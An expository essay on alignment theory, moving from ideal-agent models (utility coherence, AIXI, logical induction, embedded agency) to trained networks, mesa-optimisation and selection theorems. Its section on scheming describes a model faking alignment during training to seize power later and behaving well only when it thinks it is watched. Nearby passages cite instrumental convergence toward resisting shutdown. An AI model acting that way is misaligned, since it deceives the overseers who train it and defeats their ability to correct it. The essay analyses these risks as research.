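# From ideal agents to trained networks: what alignment theory studies and how it is tested

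## Ideal agents and trained networks

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most of it is practical work on particular systems. Alignment theory is the more general study of what an agent is, how a system comes to have goals, and what anyone can prove about its behaviour before it acts.

Alignment theorists have studied two different things, ideal agents and trained networks. They define an *ideal agent* by what it achieves (for example, it always gets the highest expected payoff, or nobody can exploit its beliefs) and set aside how anyone could build it or supply the computation it needs. A *trained network* is a neural network with the specific parameter values that a training run produced. The study of ideal agents for alignment is called *agent foundations*, though people disagree about what the term covers. The *Agent Foundations*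 index on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appears, includes posts on both decision theory and statistical learning theory.

### Expected utility and the money pump

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a utility $u(o)$ to every outcome $o$, and a probability $P(o \mid a)$ to every outcome given each action $a$. It takes the action with the largest expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$. Offered a sure outcome with utility 4 or a fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities 10 and 0, it takes the toss, which has an expected utility of 5.

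The classic support for the idea that a capable agent would maximize expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem has four premises about an agent's preferences between lotteries. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Small enough changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the agent's preference between them (independence). If all four premises hold, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

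The theorem doesn't show why an agent should meet its premises. The money pump is an argument for meeting them. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with a cherry and 100 dollars. A trader offers it a banana for the cherry and a dollar, then an apple for the banana and a dollar, then a cherry for the apple and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends the round with a cherry and 97 dollars. After 33 rounds, it has a cherry and 1 dollar.

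Arguments of this kind are called *coherence arguments*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others used them to predict that as an AI system becomes more capable, it will incur fewer such losses, and so its behaviour will more closely match the maximisation of some utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the inference in a 2023 essay, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. He argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function for preferences that meet its premises, but implies nothing about what happens to an agent whose preferences violate them. Showing that a violation leads to a loss requires a separate money pump for each premise, and Thornley thinks the pump for completeness fails.

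Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and still has none when a dollar is added to A. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music is usually like this, since a dollar more in the lawyer's salary changes nothing. An agent that holds A plus a dollar may swap it for B and then swap B for plain A, because it has no preference between the options in either swap. It would then be a dollar poorer. Its preferences allow these swaps but don't require them, so the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A plus a dollar, it refuses plain A and keeps B, and its preferences stay as incomplete as they were. Sami Petersen worked out a formal version of this defence in the same year.

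One objection to Thornley's rule is that it makes the agent's choice depend on its past. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends a money-pump argument for completeness by assuming that only the options still ahead should matter to a rational choice. Anyone who accepts this assumption must reject Thornley's rule. But it is hard to see why an opponent should accept it, since an agent loses nothing by remembering what it turned down.

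John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply, treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. They argue that the members would want to strike a bargain. Suppose a two-member committee will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. The first gives one member 3 units and takes 1 from the other, and the second does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses either offer and each member gets 0. If the members agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. A committee bound by such a bargain behaves like a single agent with complete preferences. This seems to correctly describe a pressure on agents that can foresee their offers and bind themselves. But it does not prove that capable agents must end up as utility maximisers, and on that narrower point Thornley's objection stands.

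Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function, for instance the one that gives 1 to the history the agent brings about and 0 to every other. So calling a system an expected-utility maximiser tells us little until we know what its utilities are assigned to. The theory also takes the probabilities as given, but an agent in an unfamiliar world would need some way to form them.

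### AIXI and its prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an answer to that last question. It is a reinforcement learner: in each of $m$ cycles it takes an action $a$, then receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice in cycle $k$ in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

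The equation is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The last sum includes only programs whose output agrees with everything the agent has seen, so AIXI learns by eliminating wrong hypotheses. The bracket is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do next and pick the best action at each step. A chess program looks ahead in the same way, but AIXI does so to the end of its life.

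Hutter claims that AIXI learns to predict correctly, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some (*Pareto optimality*), and that it gets the top score on a formal measure of intelligence, which is the reward a policy earns across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The definition ignores, first of all, the limits of computation. No program can output AIXI's actions, only approach them in the limit, so Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory than an algorithm. A rough approximation has nevertheless learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified poker from scratch, without being given the rules.

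The definition also leaves open the choice of the machine $U$. A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, so the choice of $U$ fixes the *prior*, the weights the agent starts with. In his 2012 article, Hutter allows "any reasonable U". This is harmless for pure prediction, since changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI.

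The main construction is the *dogmatic prior*, which can make an agent stick to any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. It uses a hellish environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations for as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The prior favours this environment over the ordinary expectations by 1 to ε, for some small ε. If ε = 0.01 and rewards are between 0 and 1, any departure from π is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if the ordinary expectations assign the maximum reward to departing. The agent therefore sticks to π whenever it expects π to be worth more than 0.01. Experience doesn't change this, because the hellish and ordinary hypotheses predict the same observations while the agent follows π, so their relative weights stay the same.

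In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can keep getting only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal machine whose intelligence measure rates that policy as almost maximally intelligent. Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal across the computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI. If two policies act differently after some history, there is a computable environment that from then on always gives the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the Gödel prior, under which AIXItl, Hutter's cut-down, computable version of AIXI, takes no action at all.

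These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Admitting only machines that can simulate some reference machine with a short program would not solve the problem. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to do so, and we would still have to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence that holds only relative to a choice of $U$.

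A more promising fix is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as though it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the optimum for any choice of machine, but to get there it must try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the criterion by entering a trap, where rewards are low and it cannot leave, because acting optimally there is easy.

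### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

AIXI knows every consequence of every hypothesis it considers. Ordinary probability theory makes the same idealisation, so it cannot describe a reasoner who is uncertain only because they have not done a calculation. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in it as in 1 + 1 = 2.

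*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, all at MIRI, models a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at the prices it lists.

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, with a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language.
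- A *deductive process* is a slow source of theorems, for example everything provable from the axioms of arithmetic in at most *n* characters by day *n*.
- A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if the time needed to write down the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*.
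- A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, judged by every assignment of truth values that the theorems so far have not ruled out, has a floor and no ceiling. In plain terms, it makes unlimited gains from a limited risk.

A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process outputs the theorem on some day *t*, and from then on every purchase yields a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader never risks more than 50*t* cents and its gains have no limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

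The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof combines traders into one supertrader, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader does not want to trade. Such prices might not exist if traders could change their trades abruptly as prices change. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above will trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

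This single criterion implies that, in the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution. More surprisingly, it implies that prices can become accurate before the sentences are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and there is no general proof that its output is always one of these numbers. The sentences "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" are quick to write down, and each can be proved by running the program, though this may take centuries. A logical inductor comes to give the *n*th sentence a probability near 1 by day *n*, because otherwise a trader who had spotted the pattern could keep profiting by buying those shares cheaply.

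The logical inductor's guarantee is asymptotic, with no useful bound on how long the learning takes, so its beliefs could be bad for any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and add that it does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. Unlike AIXI, however, the logical inductor is computable, and it drops one specific idealisation, that the reasoner knows all logical consequences.

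### Putting the agent back in the world

All three constructions also make the idealisation that the agent is outside the environment it reasons about. AIXI and its environment exchange only actions and observations, much as a player and a video game do, and nothing in the environment can alter AIXI itself. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, a long illustrated essay on the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world, made of the same materials and much smaller than the whole. They sort these problems into four groups.

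In decision theory, an agent chooses by considering what would happen if it took each action. But an agent that can inspect its own program may be able to work out which action it will take. Suppose such an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10, and chooses by looking for proofs about what each action would lead to. If it takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true, but only in the sense that any conditional with a false first half is true. Demski and Garrabrant show how the agent might find a proof of this statement, take the 5 because of it, and thereby make the statement true.

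A second group of problems concerns world-models. AIXI relies on the true environment being among its hypotheses, but an embedded agent cannot rely on this because a complete model of a world that contains the agent would not fit inside the agent. A third group concerns what Demski and Garrabrant call *robust delegation*, the question of how an agent could justifiably trust a successor or a later version of itself that is smarter than it is and whose reasoning it cannot follow in advance. The last group, *subsystem alignment*, concerns the danger that parts of an agent pursue their own goals.

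*Embedded Agency* has been influential as a list of problems, but it does not supply a successor to AIXI, Hutter's definition of an ideal agent that sits outside its environment. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) is a fair example of how work in this area proceeded. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, wants a formal definition of optimisation and of agents that sit inside the system a theory describes. He finds AIXI useful for comparison but insufficient for his purposes. He runs no experiments because he does not believe they would advance the research, and he writes that running them now would only tick off a scientific virtue.

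Much of this came from one organisation, MIRI, whose priorities have changed several times. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) dates its focus on agent foundations from 2013. At the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its technical agenda, which covered how to build a reliable reasoner (including logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in one's successors), how to correct such a system, and how to give it the right goals. From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a new, more engineering-heavy line of research. Soares said in December 2020 that this newer research had "largely failed". MIRI did not try to enlarge the agent foundations team, which stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022. In the 2024 update, MIRI ranked policy and communications above all research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and governments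 now looked more likely to act. According to a footnote, a colleague, Lisa, disagreed and thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that technical programmes would continue, but in August Demski announced that he was leaving and looking for funding. By December MIRI (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public, with support for "some AI alignment research efforts".

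### What training produces

A trained network starts from a formula rather than a definition of good reasoning. The formula turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, the *weights*. Someone supplies example inputs with the desired outputs, and the *loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual way to lower the loss is *gradient descent*, which calculates for each weight in which direction, and how steeply, a small change would raise the loss, then moves every weight a little the opposite way, and repeats. In symbols, each step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size.

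A toy network with two weights, *u* and *v*, is enough to show what matters here. Let it compute

$$f(x) = u \cdot \mathrm{relu}(x) + v \cdot \mathrm{relu}(x-3),$$

where relu(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. (Large networks contain enormous numbers of units much like these two.) The training examples are the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the desired outputs 0, 1 and 2. On all three the second term is zero, and the loss, the average squared error, comes to $\tfrac{5}{3}(u-1)^2$. Start at *u* = 0 with a step size of 0.1. Gradient descent moves *u* to 0.33, then 0.56, then 0.70, and after twenty steps *u* is within a thousandth of 1.

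Training leaves *v* at its initial value because *v* does not appear in the loss, so its gradient is zero. Suppose one network starts with *v* = 0 and another with *v* = −4. After training, both fit the data essentially perfectly. They also give the same output for every input up to 3, so a test with fresh inputs from that range would not distinguish them. At *x* = 4, however, the first network outputs 4 and the second outputs 0.

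A network's *generalisation* is how it behaves on inputs outside its training set. The training examples do not determine this, in this toy case or in any realistic one, because many settings of the weights fit them equally well. The *inductive bias* is whatever makes training end at one of these settings rather than another. Here it comes entirely from the starting value of *v*. A common adjustment, adding a small penalty on the squares of the weights to the loss, would change that. *v* would then drift towards 0 from any starting value, though *u* would end slightly below 1. With the penalty, both runs end near the first network, even though the data are the same as before.

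This part of training is awkward for alignment because developers can check what a network does on the inputs they think of, but they care most about what it will do on the ones they didn't. The network also need not be an agent in the sense of any of the three constructions. The account of weights and loss doesn't mention preferences or goals, so any that a network has came from training. Theorists came to think that this made networks the better object of study.

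The two toy networks are still closely parallel to AIXI's dogmatic and ordinary hypotheses. Those hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the obedient agent ever sees, so its prior permanently determines which one it favours. Similarly, the two networks give the same output on every training example, so the inductive bias determines which one training produces. But a theorist chooses AIXI's prior and can write it down before proving anything, while nobody chooses a large network's inductive bias in this way. It results from the combination of the network's design, starting weights and training procedure, so learning what it is requires studying networks.

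## Why theorists turned from agents in general to neural networks

The case for studying networks instead of ideal agents has four premises:

1. A theory of alignment has to tell us something about the AI systems that people will actually build.
2. Those systems will be neural networks trained by gradient descent.
3. Many different networks fit the same training data, and a theory of ideal agents does not tell us which of them training will produce.
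4. Networks have regularities that researchers can find now and that will still hold in much larger networks.

If all four are true, anyone who wants to know what a future AI will do should study how networks learn.

### How much to assume about future AI

Alignment researchers want methods that will work on systems that don't exist yet. To prove or measure anything, they have to assume something about those systems. Assuming more makes results easier to get but less likely to apply to the systems that are eventually built.

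Much of agent foundations began from the fear that training methods that work on today's chatbots will fail on their successors. Nate Soares, for example, has argued that the capabilities of AI systems will at some point take a "sharp left turn", after which the shallow motivations that made earlier systems behave well will stop working. Agent foundations researchers therefore assumed very little about future AI, often only that it would maximise expected utility for some objective. Their results would apply to any such system, but it is hard to find a way to align a system while knowing almost nothing about how it works.

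In 2023, some writers on the alignment forums proposed a middle position, which assumes that future AIs will be neural networks but leaves open what those networks will be like at a higher level. This gives researchers something to experiment on. It may also be a safer assumption than utility maximisation, given Thornley's objection that the coherence arguments don't show that AIs will maximise utility. Supporters of the position conceded that we can't learn from a science of networks what goals an AI ought to have.

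One objection to focusing on trained networks is that gradient descent may not produce the AIs that matter most. A trained network might design its own successor, which could be a hand-written search program or a network that learns by an entirely different rule. Knowledge of gradient descent would then help people align the first system but not the second. A theory of trained networks would still be useful, because a misaligned network is unlikely to design an aligned successor. But this possibility is a good reason to keep studying the older question of how an agent could justifiably trust a successor smarter than itself.

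### Goals that training leaves open

Work on ideal agents usually starts by specifying the agent's goal. Hutter, for example, defined AIXI to maximise reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when training produces an agent whose goal nobody wrote down.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches through settings of a network's weights. The network it finds might also be an optimiser, for instance if the network compares plans before acting, and they call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*.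 Training scores the network on the *base objective*, while the network scores its own plans on the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the developers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

Suppose developers train an agent to solve mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would both earn full reward. In a maze with a blue door and red objects that aren't doors, the first would go to the door and the second to the red objects. This kind of failure is dangerous because the second agent navigates as well as the first but uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

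Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in a video game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin to a random place in about 2 per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Training data can therefore fit more than one goal, and fairly small changes to the data can sometimes determine which one the agent learns.

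MIRI supported the 2019 paper, and one of its five authors, Scott Garrabrant, also co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. The turn towards training therefore began partly inside agent foundations. The paper keeps some of the older picture by assuming that a network which searches will have a coherent objective, though Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

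Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes a different part of that picture. Turner argues that training need not produce a *reward optimiser*, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather be rewarded without eating the pizza than eat it and get no reward. Many people had expected a sufficiently smart reinforcement learner to want reward, since reward is what its training maximises.

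His reason is clearest in the simplest learning rule of the kind he discusses. After the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$, the rule changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, r\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action. The reward is a number that multiplies the update. A large reward makes the action more likely next time, and nothing in the rule requires the network to represent reward or predict it. AIXI, by contrast, calculates its future reward every time it acts.

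Turner later added a note limiting the essay to this type of learner, which doesn't plan with a model of its environment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that reward *is* the target for a broad range of other algorithms, according to the question post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* Even within its limits, Turner's argument shows less than his title claims. If every pizza in training came with a reward, the data would be equally consistent with an agent whose goal is pizza and one whose goal is reward. The learning rule allows the network to have reward as its goal but doesn't force it to. Turner does establish that nobody can infer a network's goal from its reward function alone.

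In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general argument for a theory of trained networks. They argue that networks that fit the same data behave differently on new inputs because they compute their outputs in different ways, so testing alone can't show that a network is safe. Most current alignment methods, including training on human preferences or on a written constitution, work by changing the data the network learns from. Developers hope this will change the network's internal structure, and so its behaviour in new situations, but nobody understands these links well enough to predict the result.

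Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that choosing perfect data might not be enough. They use a formula from singular learning theory that weighs a solution's loss against its complexity. According to the formula, even if the behaviour that developers want has the lowest loss, a simpler solution that fits slightly worse could be more probable until the learner has seen enough examples. If human values are complicated and a simple shortcut almost matches them, training might find the shortcut and stay there. The formula is about Bayesian learning, however, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that a Bayesian would consider most probable. The researchers offer the argument as a proof of concept.

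One alternative they consider is that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making networks more capable. They reply that engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but people died in accidents as pressures and temperatures rose, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The analogy is reasonable, although it also suggests that the theory may come after the accidents.

A defender of agent foundations could say that these details are irrelevant, because agency doesn't depend on what an agent is built from. We can predict that a strong chess player will take an undefended queen without knowing whether the player is a person or a program. Likewise, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. If that's right, we may be able to tell that a network is dangerous without knowing which goal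 it has learned.

This is the best argument for continuing to study agents in general, and it is correct about what agents have in common. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would both benefit from a map of the maze. But the general theory can't predict which way either will turn once the doors are blue, or whether training has produced something that seeks anything at all. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat instrumental convergence as two claims, one about what rational agents would want and another about which patterns large networks learn from their data. Only experiments on networks can test the second claim.

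### Counting schemers

Training leaves open which goal a model ends up with, and researchers disagree about how much this should worry us. Their dispute is about *scheming*, in which a model pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must have a goal that concerns what happens after the current *episode*, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to get good results. And it must believe that getting high reward now will help it, or other AIs, gain the power to pursue that goal.

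One argument for expecting training to produce a schemer, other things equal, is that more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. A model that gets high reward honestly needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task or getting the reward. But a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well in training as a means to achieving that goal later.

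Carlsmith relies more on what he calls a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so unless we have reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, given baseline training methods and a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme, and he describes this number as a gut estimate.

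In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody argument that we should expect networks to memorise their training data rather than generalise. The supposed reason is that there are far more ways to memorise than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to give the right answers on new inputs, while one that has merely memorised can give any answers.

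Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ functions from inputs to answers, a number with more than 430 million digits. The network trains on only 992 problems, which leaves $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions that fit the training data perfectly. Networks trained on this task generalise, even though the fraction of these functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

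Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids those functions either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an extra loss term that rewarded failure on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly everything right on the training data and did no better than chance on a separate test.

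Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that if we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, we should give them equal probability. The answer this rule gives depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random radius and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

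The same is true of networks. Evan Hubinger objected that the parody treats a simple rule as one solution, when there are many ways to implement it. To see how much this matters, suppose 20 bits determine everything a learner does, and we set them at random and keep only the settings that fit the training data.

- A general rule takes 5 bits to specify. The other 15 do nothing, so $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ settings all implement the same function.
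- A lookup table takes 12 bits to store the training answers. The other 8 determine its answers to new questions, so there are $2^8 = 256$ settings, each of which implements a different function.

We drew the settings at random, so we should count settings rather than functions. Settings that generalise outnumber those that memorise by 128 to 1, even though there are 256 memorising functions for every generalising one.

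This defeats the parody, but it doesn't show that the argument for schemers is sound. Suppose a capable learner needs 10 of its 20 bits to specify the goal its developers intended. That leaves $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ honest settings. If the extra machinery for scheming takes 7 bits, the remaining 13 can encode any long-term goal, so there are $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ schemers, or 8 for each honest setting. If the machinery takes 13 bits, there are only 128 schemers, and the honest settings outnumber them 8 to 1. The result depends on whether the intended goal or the machinery for scheming takes more bits to specify, and nobody knows which does in any real network.

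One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that imagining a powerful AI already means assuming it can deceive and plan ahead, so scheming would require little extra. The same commenter granted that a schemer needs more computation to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with it.

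Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. The argument for schemers works best if a network has something like a slot for its goal, which training could fill with anything without changing the rest of the network. They think that a network instead learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that we describe the result as a goal afterwards. They imagine a hospital system that generates several plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. This is a good reason not to assume a goal slot. But a network could still have goals, even if they are messy, and Carlsmith, who also thinks messiness quite likely,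 does not conclude that it rules out scheming.

The parody hides an important difference between memorising and scheming. Fresh examples expose a network that has memorised its data, just as moving the coin exposed the agent that only went right. They don't expose a schemer, because a schemer tries to give the right answer whenever it thinks it is in training. So the fact that networks generalise well is strong evidence against the parody's conclusion but much weaker evidence against scheming. It is hard to see how Belrose and Pope get from this evidence to their estimate that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

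A real network has continuous weights instead of bits, so instead of counting settings, theorists can measure volume, the share of all possible weights that behave in a given way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, try to estimate this volume. They start from a trained network's weights, move in a random direction, and measure how far they can go before the network's outputs change by more than a small amount. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into an estimate. A few very long directions account for almost all the volume, and random directions nearly always miss them. To reduce this error, they sample the flatter directions more often and correct for having done so. They estimate that the chance of getting the small language model Pythia 31M by drawing weights at random is 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

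Scherlis and Belrose then compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, each with 3.4 million weights. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, which is what we would expect if networks generalise well because the solutions that generalise have larger volumes. But for much of training its volume was larger, and it fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps. They explain that the poison at first only slows learning, and volume tends to shrink as a network learns. They call the results "broadly consistent" with their hypothesis, and say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The poisoned network was trained to generalise badly, and nobody has made the same comparison for a schemer.

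Even if we could measure volume perfectly, we might not be able to predict what training produces. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard and colleagues, defines a more direct quantity, the probability that an optimiser starting from random weights ends at a given function. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches of the data.) This probability can differ from volume. In the network with two weights, *u* and *v*, solutions with *v* near 0 take up no more volume than solutions with *v* near −4, yet with a small penalty on large weights, training always ends with *v* near 0.

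Counting goals makes scheming look likely only because it gives every goal equal weight, and counting functions the same way leads to the false prediction that networks never generalise. Measuring weights and following training from its starting points are better methods because they reflect how people actually make networks, but neither has yet produced evidence about scheming. Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate of the chance of scheming and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent both rest on guesses about training's inductive bias, which neither side has measured. A better definition of rational agency would not narrow the gap between the estimates, because the disagreement is about training.

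### Whether present models are enough to study

Studying networks now is useful only if the findings will still be true later. Supporters of the shift pointed to some early findings that might last. Researchers in Max Tegmark's lab found evidence that networks learn a sequence of separate skills, the most useful first, and that this explains why loss falls so smoothly as networks grow. Other researchers removed about 80 per cent of a trained image network's weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained the smaller network to nearly the same performance as the original.

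The finding about skills is relevant to the sharp left turn. If general intelligence has a small, simple core, then networks that learn the most useful skills first, and small skills quickly, should learn that core early in training. A sudden jump late in training would then be unlikely. This inference requires the finding to hold in networks far larger than the ones tested, and other researchers dispute some of these conclusions. But it is at least a claim about future AI that an experiment could undermine.

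A more basic worry is that present models may not be agents in the relevant sense. Someone who fears an AI with lasting goals might learn little from even careful measurements of a network that classifies photographs or predicts the next word. Carlsmith's three requirements make this worry easier to assess, because a model may meet some of them and not others.

He expects advanced models that work with the live internet to understand their own situation, because this helps with their tasks and the information is easy to find. He also thinks that training on long tasks makes longer-term goals more likely. So the worry is weaker for models trained on long tasks than for models that only predict text. But training on long tasks is not enough to show that a model has goals extending beyond the training episode. Suppose an episode lasts a day, and an agent spends it working on a program and receives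 its reward at the end. An agent that cares only about that day's reward would work as hard as one with longer-term goals. To find out whether the agent cares about anything later, researchers would need a case in which doing well today conflicts with some benefit tomorrow, or a way to read its goals from its internal activity.

Present models may well be agentic enough to study, but researchers developed much of the theory for networks that don't choose their own data. A fixed collection of text stays the same whatever the network does, but when a network learns by acting, its actions determine which situations it sees next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this feedback as an open challenge, which will require statistics that do not treat each example as an independent draw from the same source.

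## Theorems about what training selects

Theorists can also work between the study of ideal agents and the study of particular networks. They can prove general results about agents by starting from the process that produces an agent instead of from a definition of a good one. If training, evolution or a market keeps only what performs well, then whatever it keeps must have the properties that good performance requires. Such results might still hold if people build AI differently, because they depend on selection for good performance and not on gradient descent.

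### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) gave this programme its name. A *selection theorem* is a result about what sort of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour in some broad class of environments. Wentworth describes an agent by the structures that represent its goals and beliefs, the inputs and outputs of each structure, and how the structures relate to the physical system that implements them. A theorem usually assumes part of this description and derives another part.

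One of his examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose gamblers bet at even odds on a coin that they win 60 per cent of the time, and each always stakes the same fraction of their wealth. Staking half has an expected gain of 10 per cent a round, compared with 4 per cent for staking a fifth. But in a typical run of 100 rounds, with 60 wins and 40 losses, a gambler who stakes half ends up with about a thirtieth of their starting wealth, while one who stakes a fifth ends up with more than seven times theirs. A fifth is the best fraction to stake in such a run, so after enough rounds nearly all the money belongs to gamblers who stake close to a fifth. The game selects gamblers who act as if they valued the logarithm of their wealth, whatever they care about.

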